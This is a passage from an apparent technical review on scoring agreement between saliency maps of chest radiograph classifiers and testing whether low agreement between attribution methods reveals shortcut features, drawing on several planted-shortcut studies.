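Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two maps rank the cells in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. Because it uses only ranks, it can compare methods whose values are on different scales. But it counts every cell equally, and most of a radiograph usually has little to do with the finding. Suppose two maps on a 7 by 7 grid have the same ranking, except that the five hottest cells on each are sixth to tenth on the other, in the same order. The squared differences in rank add up to 250 and the correlation is 0.99, yet the maps share none of their top five cells.

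The overlap of the top $k$% looks only at those hot cells. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the sets of cells in the top $k$% of each map, the intersection over union is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{|T_a \cup T_b|}.$$

Some studies instead report the fraction $f$ of top cells that the two maps share. When both sets are the same size, IoU equals $f/(2-f)$, so maps that share half their top cells have an IoU of only one third. IoU ignores the order of cells within the top set and everything outside it. It also ignores distance, so hot spots in neighbouring cells score 0, just as hot spots in opposite lungs do. On a 7 by 7 grid the top 10% is five cells, and the IoU of a pair can take only six values (0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 and 1). Larger input images allow more values because they produce a finer grid. Chapagai and colleagues used 320 by 320 pixels, which gave their convolutional network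 a final grid of 10 by 10.

A fixed percentage also forces every map to highlight the same area, whether the network used one small spot or half the chest. Elangovan and Ting instead scaled each map from 0 to 1 and kept every cell above 0.2. The highlighted area can then vary, but the overlap that two maps would reach by chance varies with it.

Structural similarity, or SSIM, comes from research on image quality, and Arun and colleagues used it to compare maps from retrained networks. It slides a small window over both maps and computes in each position

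$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance between the maps, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. The final value is the average over all windows. SSIM rewards similar local patterns, but a window that is blank in both maps counts as a perfect match. If 90% of windows are blank in both maps and the other 10% score 0, the average is still 0.9. The result also depends on the window size and on how the software scaled the maps.

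The last option is to compare anatomical regions. A segmentation program outlines structures such as the heart and the upper and lower parts of each lung, and the researcher computes the share of each map's attribution that falls in each region. If the two maps' shares in region $r$ are $p_r$ and $q_r$, summing the smaller share over all regions gives a simple similarity measure from 0 to 1. This measure tolerates small differences in location and has an obvious clinical meaning, but it cannot distinguish attribution to a drain from attribution to air in the same part of the lung, which is the case link 1 concerns.

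Chapagai and colleagues divided the whole chest's share of the attribution by its share of the image area. They called this ratio enrichment, and it equals 1 when attribution is spread evenly. For one network, the correlation between different methods' enrichment across images ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, depending on the methods and the hospital. Because this correlation describes a whole set of images, it does not show whether the maps agree for a particular patient. Two maps that highlight opposite lungs can also have the same enrichment. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* does not need segmentation because it divides images into blocks and compares how models rank them, but it also does this over a whole dataset.

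### Agreement by chance

Two unrelated maps still overlap by chance. If each keeps a fraction $p$ of the image and the kept regions are located independently, they share about $p^2$ of the image and together cover about $2p - p^2$, so the expected IoU is roughly $p/(2-p)$. This is 0.0625/0.4375 ≈ 0.14 for the top 25% and 0.01/0.19 ≈ 0.05 for the top 10%.

Real maps exceed these values even when they agree on nothing specific to the patient, because attribution tends to fall in the chest rather than the corners of the film. The right-hand column below gives the values for two maps that place all their hot cells in the central half of the image but are otherwise unrelated.

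| Part of each map kept | Expected IoU, anywhere in the image | Expected IoU, central half only |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Top 10% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Top 25% | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Saliency maps can overlap partly because the object is in the centre of each image. Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, kept the top 25% of each saliency map for images of blood parasites and found a mean IoU of 0.58 between methods. That is far above the 0.14 expected by chance, but each image was a tight crop around one object. A map that was simply hottest in the middle overlapped the marked parasites with an IoU of 0.41, so 0.14 is too low a baseline for these images.

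Smoothness can raise the average IoU between unrelated maps. If every map consists of one blob that covers one of ten equal patches of the image at random, two unrelated maps match in one image out of ten, with an IoU of 1, and don't overlap in the other nine. The average IoU is then 0.10 instead of 0.05, and a perfect score on a single image is weak evidence that the maps are related. Rank correlation has an expected value of 0 for unrelated maps, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.14 for 49 independent cells. Neighbouring cells in a smooth map are not independent, so the real spread is wider.

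A better estimate of chance comes from mismatched images. The researcher compares one method's map of one patient with another method's map of a different patient, and repeats this for many pairs of patients. These comparisons keep the smoothness of the maps and their pull towards the chest, and remove only what is specific to the patient. Arun and colleagues used the same idea to set the pass mark for their randomisation test. If $A_0$ is the average similarity between mismatched maps, a corrected score is

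$$A' = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

After correction for chance, an IoU of 0.40 becomes 0.37 if the average IoU for mismatched pairs of patients is 0.05, but 0.14 if that average is 0.30. The two patients in each mismatched pair should have the same finding and the same type of film. In the NIH test set of Chapagai and colleagues, 38% of radiographs were anteroposterior, a view that makes the heart look larger. Pairing patients across views would make the estimate of chance agreement too low.

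Mismatching does not control for image features that every method highlights regardless of what the network learned. The comparison on a randomised copy of the classifier, described earlier, controls for these features.

### What practitioners count as disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues asked 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies what they meant by disagreement. Of these, 84% mentioned different top features, 76% a different direction of effect, 72% a different order among the top features, and 64% a different order among features they cared about. 96% said the raw values from different methods were not comparable. The researchers turned the answers into six measures, including the fraction $f$ of shared top features and rank correlation.

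They then compared six methods on two tables of personal data, a set of news articles and 1,449 photographs. On the tables, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups agreed poorly with each other. This is expected if the first group measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution.

On the photographs, the average rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 over all pixels. It was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both hide parts of an image at random and fit a simple model to the changes in output. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole outlined regions instead of pixels, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that this explains much of the gap. However, the two pairs differed in method as well as in unit, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to the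 units. The signs of the scores may also have contributed, since Integrated Gradients reverses the sign of the gradient wherever a pixel is darker than the reference.

A survey in the same paper suggests that people may see disagreement between explanations even when their rank correlation is high. Participants compared pairs of explanations for a model with seven input features. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the case with the highest rank correlation, yet in 68% of answers participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as trusting the newest method, and five had no way to resolve them.

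### When disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only as far as the methods share four choices. These are the value function (the rule for what the model outputs when some features are missing), the baseline, the path from the baseline to the image, and the perturbations, meaning the altered images that a method tries out. If two methods differ in these, they answer different questions, and it would be odd if they gave the same answer. The authors propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

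1. Check that both methods explain the same output in the same units, such as pixels or patches.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure the approximation error of each method against a run with more samples.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if these checks do not explain it.

The third step is easy to skip. Bitew and colleagues ran LIME with 100 perturbations, where 1,000 is common, and did not measure how much its maps varied between runs. Some of the disagreement they found may therefore be noise. Running each method twice gives an approximate upper limit on the correlation between methods. If the maps from one method correlate at 0.6 between runs and those from another at 0.8, random error alone would limit the correlation between the two methods to about $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.8}$, or 0.69.

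The principle, applied strictly, rules out the set of methods suggested earlier, since SmoothGrad has no baseline and Grad-CAM has no path. Choosing methods that meet the conditions only partly solves the problem, because the more choices two methods share, the closer they come to being the same method. Link 1 partly avoids this problem because it compares images using the same methods throughout, so the choices alone cannot explain why agreement is lower on one image than on another.

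Low agreement between two saliency maps can be due to the image. In a linear model, the gradient map is the same for every scan, while gradient × input changes with the brightness of each pixel. Agreement between the two therefore varies from patient to patient, although the model applies the same weights to every scan. A low score reflects both the model and the image, and separating their effects requires an experiment that changes what the model relies on while keeping the image the same.

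Elangovan and Ting argue that stability belongs to a model and a method as a pair, so a claim of stability that doesn't name the method is as incomplete as a claim of statistical significance that doesn't name the test. They want journals to require results from at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, and regulators to require device makers to specify the method they use. They compared each method only with itself, at two stages of training, so their measurements don't show whether two methods highlight the same places. But their argument also applies to agreement scores. A score describes one network with one set of methods, so a cut-off chosen for one network can mean something different for another.

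### Agreement as evidence

The opposite view is that differences between methods are an advantage, because when methods that work differently highlight the same place, the result is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, mark the pixels where two maps are both more than one standard deviation above their own averages, and treat these as stronger evidence of important regions. If two methods each wrongly highlighted a given patch in 10% of images, and their errors were independent, they would both highlight it in only 1% of images.

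The errors are unlikely to be independent because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the maps all come from the same model. The methods also share the image. *Feature salience* (2026) reports tests with watermarked images in which most attribution methods behaved alike. Whether the watermark helped to predict the label explained at most 3% of the variation in the importance they gave it. When the researchers inverted the colours, most methods gave the watermark less importance instead of more. Methods that respond to the same conspicuous feature, such as a chest drain, will agree about it even if the model makes little use of it.

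Agreement between closely related methods is even weaker evidence. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep recordings, supported its choice of DeepLIFT by comparing how it and GradientSHAP, a form of expected gradients, ranked the importance of whole channels. The rank correlation was 0.93, but a high correlation was likely from the start because DeepLIFT approximates Integrated Gradients in some conditions. Within individual channels, the agreement was moderate or lower.

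Agreement between expected gradients and Grad-CAM is more useful, because a hot spot that appears in both maps is less likely to come from the reference scans used by expected gradients or the coarse grid used by Grad-CAM. The hot spot could still be either disease or a shortcut.

Some researchers try to resolve disagreement by merging the maps. Xu and colleagues combined ten methods using several voting systems, then masked the 20 highest-ranked patches. On a fidelity measure where lower is better, the best single method scored 0.34 on photographs, and a simple average of all ten scored 0.37. Voting beat the best single method, with scores of 0.30 to 0.32, only after the researchers selected methods whose rankings fitted the statistical assumptions behind the vote. The pattern was similar on images of skin lesions. A merged map may be worth showing to clinicians, but it discards the disagreement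 that the hypothesis depends on. Training a network until its explanations agree, an approach that Elangovan and Ting mention, has the same problem, because the level of agreement would then be a product of the training and could no longer serve as a warning. *ConsensusXAI* instead measures how consistent explanations are across images of the same class.

### Fixing the score in advance

Three similarity measures, three ways of treating negative values and four sizes of top set give 36 possible scores. If none were related to the model's errors and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one reaching significance at the 5% level would be 84%. The scores are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but a researcher who tries them all and reports only the best has very little evidence that agreement is related to errors. Judging agreement by eye does not avoid this problem. *XALIGN*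 (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays explanations side by side and relies on experts to spot the contradictions. That suits exploration, but a viewer who knows which outputs were wrong may start to see disagreement in those cases.

The remedy is to choose the score using development scans from patients who are not in the test set, without looking at errors, shortcut labels or readings. Chapagai and colleagues used half of their NIH test patients for fitting and the other half for evaluation, stated three hypotheses beforehand and labelled later analyses as exploratory. Bitew and colleagues fixed their cut-offs before evaluating the test set, acknowledged that the values had no theoretical basis, and reported how the results changed across a grid of alternatives.

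A sensible main score for this hypothesis is the IoU of the top 10% on the Grad-CAM grid, averaged over pairs and corrected with mismatched images. It matches what most practitioners mean by disagreement and covers the hot spots a clinician would notice. Rank correlation and the finer grid can serve as secondary scores. The written plan should also cover awkward cases. For example, a map that is zero everywhere has no ranks and no top 10%, so the plan should state whether such an image counts as low agreement or is excluded.

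Most analyses can use the score as a continuous number. A cut-off is necessary only for sorting cases into groups, as in a reader study. A percentile is easier to defend than a round number, so low agreement could mean the lowest quarter of development scans. Each finding needs its own cut-off because an enlarged heart fills much of the chest and a nodule may fill one cell, so a single cut-off could sort scans by finding instead of by agreement. If the developers retrain the network, the researchers keep the same percentile and recompute the cut-off from the new maps of the development scans.

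## Testing whether disagreement points to a shortcut

Link 1 is the claim that low agreement indicates that the model relies on an ambiguous shortcut feature. To test it, we need cases where we already know what the model used. The simplest are imaginary models with formulas short enough to check by hand.

### A constructed example

Each of the four imaginary models below has three inputs: a lesion $x_1$, a marker $x_2$ and a weak background cue $x_3$. All three are present in the image, so each input equals 1, and the baseline for Integrated Gradients is 0. Every model gives the image a score of 1.1. The brackets list the attributions in the order $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$.

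| What raises the score | Formula | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | Score without marker | Score without lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either lesion or marker is enough | $1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2)+0.1x_3$ | (0, 0, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Lesion only, levelling off | $1-(1-x_1)^2+0.1x_3$ | (0, 0, 0.1) | (1, 0, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Marker only | $x_2+0.1x_3$ | (0, 1, 0.1) | (0, 1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 1.1 |
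| Lesion and marker add half each | $0.5x_1+0.5x_2+0.1x_3$ | (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first two models show the saturation described earlier. In the model where either feature is enough, the derivative with respect to the lesion is $1-x_2$, which is 0 because the marker is present. The derivative with respect to the marker is also 0, because the lesion is present. Both derivatives fall linearly from 1 to 0 on the path from the baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5.

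The two methods also disagree about the lesion-only model, which doesn't use the marker. Its derivative with respect to the lesion is $2(1-x_1)$, which is 0 at the image but averages 1 along the path. The two maps are identical for the marker-only model, which ignores the disease, and for the model in which the lesion and the marker add half each. Disagreement can therefore come from redundancy between a lesion and a marker or from a score that levels off, and a model that uses only a shortcut can produce identical maps.

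Using SmoothGrad instead of the plain gradient would not change these results. The derivatives in all four models are constant or linear in the inputs, so the added noise averages out.

The similarity measure affects which model appears to have the most disagreement between the two maps. Rank correlation is −1 for the model in which either feature is enough and 0 for the lesion-only model, which would favour link 1. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists of values, is 0.14 and 0.10 respectively, so by this measure the lesion-only model has more disagreement.

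The last two columns of the table distinguish all four models, which the agreement between maps cannot do. When either the lesion or the marker is enough for the model, erasing the marker leaves the score at 1.1, so a researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model ignored the marker. The model's reliance on the marker shows only in an image that has the marker and no lesion.

A perfect account of which features a model uses would still not show whether those features are signs of disease. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes this argument about scientific models in general. Accuracy compares a model's outputs with outcomes, and faithfulness compares an explanation with the model, so neither involves the mechanism of the disease. We need medical knowledge to tell that a rim of air is a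 sign of pneumothorax and a chest drain is a treatment for it.

### Planting a shortcut

Real networks have no such readable formulas, but researchers can influence what a network learns by adding a shortcut to its training images. A direct test of link 1 would have five steps:

1. Add a marker to some of the training images that show the disease, at several different rates.
2. Train clean and contaminated networks, each from several random starting points.
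3. Establish what each network relies on by adding and removing the marker and the disease.
4. Compute the agreement score for the same test images on every network.
5. Calculate the AUROC with which low agreement separates images where either feature is enough from images where only the disease counts.

Every network gets the same images, so if saliency methods agree less on a radiograph for contaminated networks than for clean ones, the radiograph itself cannot be the reason. The clean networks are essential because the methods often disagree even without contamination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable.

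The rate of contamination can affect which features the network learns. The network can ignore signs of disease if every diseased image carries the marker, but if only half do, it needs those signs to classify the rest and may learn to treat either the marker or the disease as sufficient. If the constructed example is a guide, agreement could be lowest at intermediate rates and recover when the shortcut is strongest. A study that compared only a clean network with a fully contaminated one would miss this pattern.

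The marker's position also matters, because a tag in the corner is easy to paste and to recognise on a map but isn't ambiguous in the way a chest drain is. A closer imitation would be a drawn tube that ends in the air of a pneumothorax, with the same tube elsewhere on the film for comparison. The clean networks should also be trained with the marker on equal shares of images with and without the disease. Otherwise their maps might highlight the marker on a test image simply because it is unfamiliar.

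The third step ideally uses four versions of each radiograph: with both features, with each one alone and with neither. Removing a disease convincingly is difficult, so researchers could instead start from normal radiographs and add the disease with an image generator, as Cooke and colleagues did. Radiologists would have to check the generated images, because that generator often enlarged the heart as well.

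With 200 images of each kind, an agreement score that carried no information would produce an AUROC between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of experiments. More images would narrow that range, but each condition also needs several networks because another training run might give a different result.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether agreement between attribution methods can be used to detect shortcuts, but the materials for such a test exist. *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial for students, includes code that plants a marker in small chest radiographs of children and computes maps with five methods, four of them gradient-based. Other studies have carried out individual steps of the test.

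### Confirming that the network uses the shortcut

In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) found clear evidence that networks can rely on a shortcut. They assigned a symbol to each of five findings and stamped the symbols on chest radiographs used for training. About 81% of the images carried the symbols of the findings present, 9% carried the symbols of the absent findings, and 10% carried none. They then tested the networks on 234 radiographs from a different dataset. The table shows the average AUROC over the five findings.

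| Training images | No symbols in the test | Symbol on images with the finding | Symbol on images without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Stamped | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

An AUROC of 0.001 means that the network ranked nearly every image with a symbol and no finding above nearly every image with the finding and no symbol. Further training on about 2,200 unmarked radiographs raised the AUROC only to 0.012.

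The contaminated network did as well as the clean one on unmarked images, so it had learned real signs of disease along with the symbols. A radiograph that contains both signs of disease and a symbol therefore gives it two sources of evidence, which is the situation in link 1. An ordinary test on unmarked images would not have revealed that the network had also learned the symbols.

Networks trained on contaminated data can differ in how much they rely on the shortcut. Palepu and Beam also trained a network to match stamped radiographs with their written reports, which give it little reason to learn the symbols. After the same further training, this network scored 0.648 when the symbols were on the wrong images. Researchers who label every case from a network trained on contaminated data as "reliant" would mislabel some cases.

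Real markers are harder to control, because hospitals placed them for their own reasons. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied classifiers with this problem. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes their approach. Radiologists used saliency maps to judge whether a model focused on laterality markers (letters that identify the patient's left or right side), arrows, other annotations or the image borders. The researchers then generated versions of the images with a different COVID-19 status to show both relevant and spurious features.

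Swapping a suspected shortcut between images gives stronger evidence that a network uses it than a radiologist's reading of a saliency map does. If someone exchanges the laterality markers between films of patients with and without COVID-19, and the scores follow the markers, the network relies on them. Swapping also keeps a marker on each film, whereas covering the marker with a blank rectangle may change the score just because the rectangle looks unusual.

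### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what saliency maps show when a network's reliance on a shortcut is known. They studied networks that estimate bone age from hand radiographs, grade arthritis from knee radiographs and identify dog breeds. They planted three shortcuts: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They paired each shortcut with a single class. In the hand radiographs, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

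To measure reliance on a shortcut, they took images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to a class other than the shortcut's. They then added the shortcut and counted how often the network switched to the shortcut's class. A network counted as contaminated if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class. This avoids the problem in the constructed example because the network had not already assigned the images to the shortcut's class.

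They then used four gradient-based methods to compute maps for tagged images. They used structural similarity, where 1 means identical, to compare each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. Each cell in the table gives the score for the contaminated network first and the clean network second.

| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
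| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The contaminated networks' maps highlighted the tag, but the clean networks' maps often resembled the ideal map almost as much. For SmoothGrad on knee radiographs, the difference in similarity was 0.01. For the plain gradient on dog images, the clean network appeared to rely on the tag more than the contaminated one. A user who treated a highlighted tag as proof of reliance would wrongly flag many clean networks.

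Part of this similarity may come from blank areas, which structural similarity counts as matches. This is less of a problem for the comparison between clean and contaminated networks, because both were scored with the same measure against the same ideal map.

An unknown shortcut is harder to find, because the user may only see maps of images that lack it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the contaminated and clean networks' maps of untagged images. The similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. They concluded that nobody would notice the problem from the maps. But by their own rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 indicate only weak similarity, so most of the maps did change. A user with only one network, though, has nothing to compare it with. Even with a second network, a difference could be harmless, since retraining alone can change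 the maps a great deal.

None of the four methods revealed the blurred-background shortcut, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A hot spot can mark the location of a tag, but the blur surrounds the whole hand. An agreement score built from hot spots would probably have the same weakness.

These experiments compared each method's map with an ideal map or with the same method's map from another network, but not with maps from other methods. The false alarms are still relevant to link 1 because they support the earlier concern that methods can agree on a conspicuous feature that the network barely uses.

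### Three artefacts in chest radiographs

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, came closer to the design above because they varied the strength of the shortcut. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest radiographs after adding one of three artefacts to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the images with the condition. The artefacts were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanting strip that hid the bottom of the image. They left images of normal hearts unchanged. The test images contained the same artefact at the same rate, so the AUROC rose with contamination, to almost 1 at 100%, and the most contaminated network would have seemed the best to anyone who saw only that figure.

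The researchers measured sensitivity to the artefact as the share of its pixels that were among the 10% of pixels with the highest saliency in the map. They also calculated the correlation between the maps of an image with and without the artefact, which should be low if the artefact changes the network's decision.

Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, the two gradient-based methods in the study, did poorly. Guided Backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the network relied on the artefact. Adebayo and colleagues had found that, of their four methods, it was the best at highlighting a known tag but also the most prone to false alarms on the hand and knee radiographs. Both studies' results would make sense if Guided Backpropagation mostly highlights conspicuous edges.

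SHAP, which hides regions of the image and measures how the output changes, was very good at finding the tag but did poorly on the vertical lines. It scores whole regions, and the small tag probably fitted inside one. Attri-Net, a classifier that produces a map first and bases its decision on it, gave the most balanced results. In the hardest examples, only Attri-Net's maps showed the vertical lines in a form a person could recognise. But Attri-Net cannot explain an existing network, because it replaces that network.

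When an artefact was present, SHAP tended to highlight only the artefact, while Attri-Net also highlighted signs of an enlarged heart. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two classifiers may have made their decisions differently. If so, each map could be right about its own classifier, and the difference between the maps would not help determine whether either classifier used an ambiguous shortcut.

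The study's choice of images limits what it can show about link 1. To be sure that the artefact mattered, the researchers kept only images where adding or removing it reversed the network's decision. This excluded the ambiguous cases, where the heart alone would have been enough. In some tests at 100% contamination, no images met the condition. A test of link 1 needs images where removing either feature alone leaves the decision unchanged, but removing both changes it.

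### Do methods agree about a planted shortcut?

The evidence closest to link 1 comes from photographs and suggests that a pure shortcut increases agreement. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) trained a small network to distinguish cats from dogs. They gave 90% of the training images a coloured patch, red for cats and blue for dogs. Accuracy was 96.5% on test images with the usual colours and 54% with random colours, so the network had learned little about the animals. Four attribution methods placed nearly all the heat inside the patch on a cat with a red patch and a dog with a blue one.

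When the patch was green or cyan, colours with no link to either animal, the heat spread out and didn't highlight a clear object. Low agreement on such an image could mean that the network found no familiar evidence, rather than two competing sources of it. The researchers published example images but no agreement score. They also used closely related methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and a form of expected gradients, so agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks.

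*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, reports a similar exercise with a planted marker. In images with the marker, the hottest point fell on it 96% of the time for the plain gradient map and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM, so both methods pointed to the marker in 96% of these images. In images without the marker, the hottest point still fell on the marker's usual position 56% of the time for the plain gradient and 92% for Grad-CAM, so only one method pointed to the empty position in at least 36% of these images.

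The textbook treats the heat on the empty marker position as a sign that the network still relies on the marker. This is possible, since a network can use the absence of a marker as evidence. If so, the methods disagreed most on images without the shortcut. A warning based on low agreement would have flagged these images and missed those with the marker.

A saliency map can also miss a shortcut when the model errs because the shortcut feature is absent from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers trained a network to associate a planted patch with sheep. The network then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, and Grad-CAM could not show why because the patch was not in the image. The researchers traced which training images had most influenced the output and found the patch in those images.

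The same limit applies to the most dangerous errors of a classifier that uses chest drains as a shortcut, which are missed pneumothoraces in patients who have no drain yet. Their radiographs contain no drain that the saliency map could highlight instead of the air, so link 1 gives no reason to expect low agreement.

### Whether users recognise the problem

Maps that reveal a shortcut are useful only if people act on them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on photographs with every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of backgrounds correctly when the pictures contained no animal. In one comparison, the maps from all 15 attribution methods closely matched a reference map of the background, with similarities from 0.78 to 0.98.

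A stricter comparison used a mask that gave all the credit to the background and none to the animal. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. One of those two had scored 0.98 in the other comparison, the highest of any method, so whether it appears to agree with the rest about the shortcut depends on how the researcher compares the maps.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

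| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants said the maps for the model that relied on the background did not highlight what they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some recommended the model. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because of its predictions. Its maps looked much like those of a correctly trained model. Correct predictions may therefore reassure people even when the map looks wrong.

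In a larger experiment two years later, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate a dog breed classifier and warned only half of them about possible shortcuts. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a contaminated model a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, with or without the warning. The median was 4 among people who saw no explanation of the model's output. It fell to 2 only among people who had the warning and saw a test of how strongly the model responded to a named concept, such as the tag. No group without the warning conclusively rejected the contaminated model.

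Neither experiment tested clinicians, who know much better than the public where a disease should appear. But an agreement score would give users even less information than these maps did, because they could not tell from a single low number what to look for.

### Comparing models instead of methods

Recent audits apply one attribution method to several models, so disagreement between methods can't confuse the results. OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, needs three networks. In its chest radiograph experiment, the disease was pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and the suspected shortcut was the patient's sex. The audited network learned from 10,000 radiographs, all but 50 of them from women with an effusion or men without one. The baseline network learned the same task from equal numbers of radiographs for each combination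 of sex and diagnosis. A third network learned to predict sex.

The software divides each Grad-CAM map into blocks, ranks the blocks from most to least important, and takes the median rank of each block over the whole test set. It then asks whether the audited network and the sex network favour the same blocks for reasons that the baseline network does not explain. If $r_{ts}$ is the correlation between the audited network and the sex network, and $r_{tb}$ and $r_{sb}$ are their correlations with the baseline, the partial correlation is

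$$\rho = \frac{r_{ts} - r_{tb}\,r_{sb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{tb}^2)(1-r_{sb}^2)}}.$$

For example, suppose both networks correlate at 0.6 with the baseline. A correlation of 0.36 between the two networks is then no more than expected, and $\rho$ is 0. If they correlate with each other at 0.8, $\rho$ is 0.69, and the extra similarity suggests that the audited network uses regions that reveal sex.

On the radiographs, the partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the size of the blocks. It fell towards zero as the researchers raised the share of exceptions in the training data from 0.5% to 40%. Link 1 lacks this kind of evidence, in which researchers change the strength of the shortcut and the score changes with it. The researchers also showed that a network can contain information about sex without relying on it to the same degree. A simple classifier could predict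 the patient's sex from the internal features of both the audited ResNet-50 (AUROC 0.924) and the baseline network (AUROC 0.909).

Finding the shortcut did little to fix it on chest radiographs. The researchers reduced the influence of the suspect regions and increased the influence of regions linked to the disease. On photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75% for one network and from 17% to 38% for another. On chest radiographs, it rose from 26% to 30% for one network and fell from 35% to 33% for the other. The researchers suggest that signs of sex are spread across the chest, partly through the shadow of breast tissue, and that an effusion has no fixed location either.

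OSCAR gives one result for a whole dataset, so it cannot show which patients a shortcut affects. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to single images. For each image, the adapted method computes one partial correlation for the shortcut and another for the disease, along with maps of the blocks that contribute to each. It then groups images with similar patterns.

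They tested it on five datasets with deliberately unbalanced training sets. On chest radiographs, the audited ResNet-50's accuracy differed by 41 percentage points between the best and worst groups of patients, compared with 12 points for the network trained on balanced data. The shortcut maps were concentrated around the breast shadow and the lower part of the image outside the lungs, while the disease maps were concentrated in the lungs. The researchers also used known errors in half of the test images to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors in every dataset.

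Achara and colleagues masked one-eighth of each image to check whether the networks used these regions. Masking the blocks that mattered most for the disease lowered accuracy more than masking random blocks in every case except the ResNet on skin lesions. Masking the shortcut blocks had weaker and less consistent effects. It reduced the gap between groups on chest radiographs but widened it on some other datasets. The authors caution that the output can also change because masked images look unlike the training data.

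The masks also left out blocks that ranked high for both the shortcut and the disease. This made the comparison cleaner, but like the image selection of Sun and colleagues, it dropped the ambiguous cases and kept those where shortcut and disease are easy to tell apart.

A planted-shortcut test could usefully compare the agreement score with the partial correlation for single images. The partial correlation needs two extra networks and a label for the suspected shortcut on every training image. The agreement score needs only the network under study, so it would be the better choice if both worked equally well. If the partial correlation worked better, hospitals would have little reason to use the agreement score for known shortcuts such as drains, but they could still use it for shortcuts that nobody has thought to label.

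## Comparing saliency maps with what radiologists mark

A radiologist marks where the disease is, and the researcher checks whether the saliency map highlights that area. Unlike an audit such as OSCAR, this comparison does not need a suspected shortcut. It measures plausibility, which matters for link 2 because a clinician who sees a heatmap can judge only whether it highlights a sensible place.

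### How a reading becomes a reference

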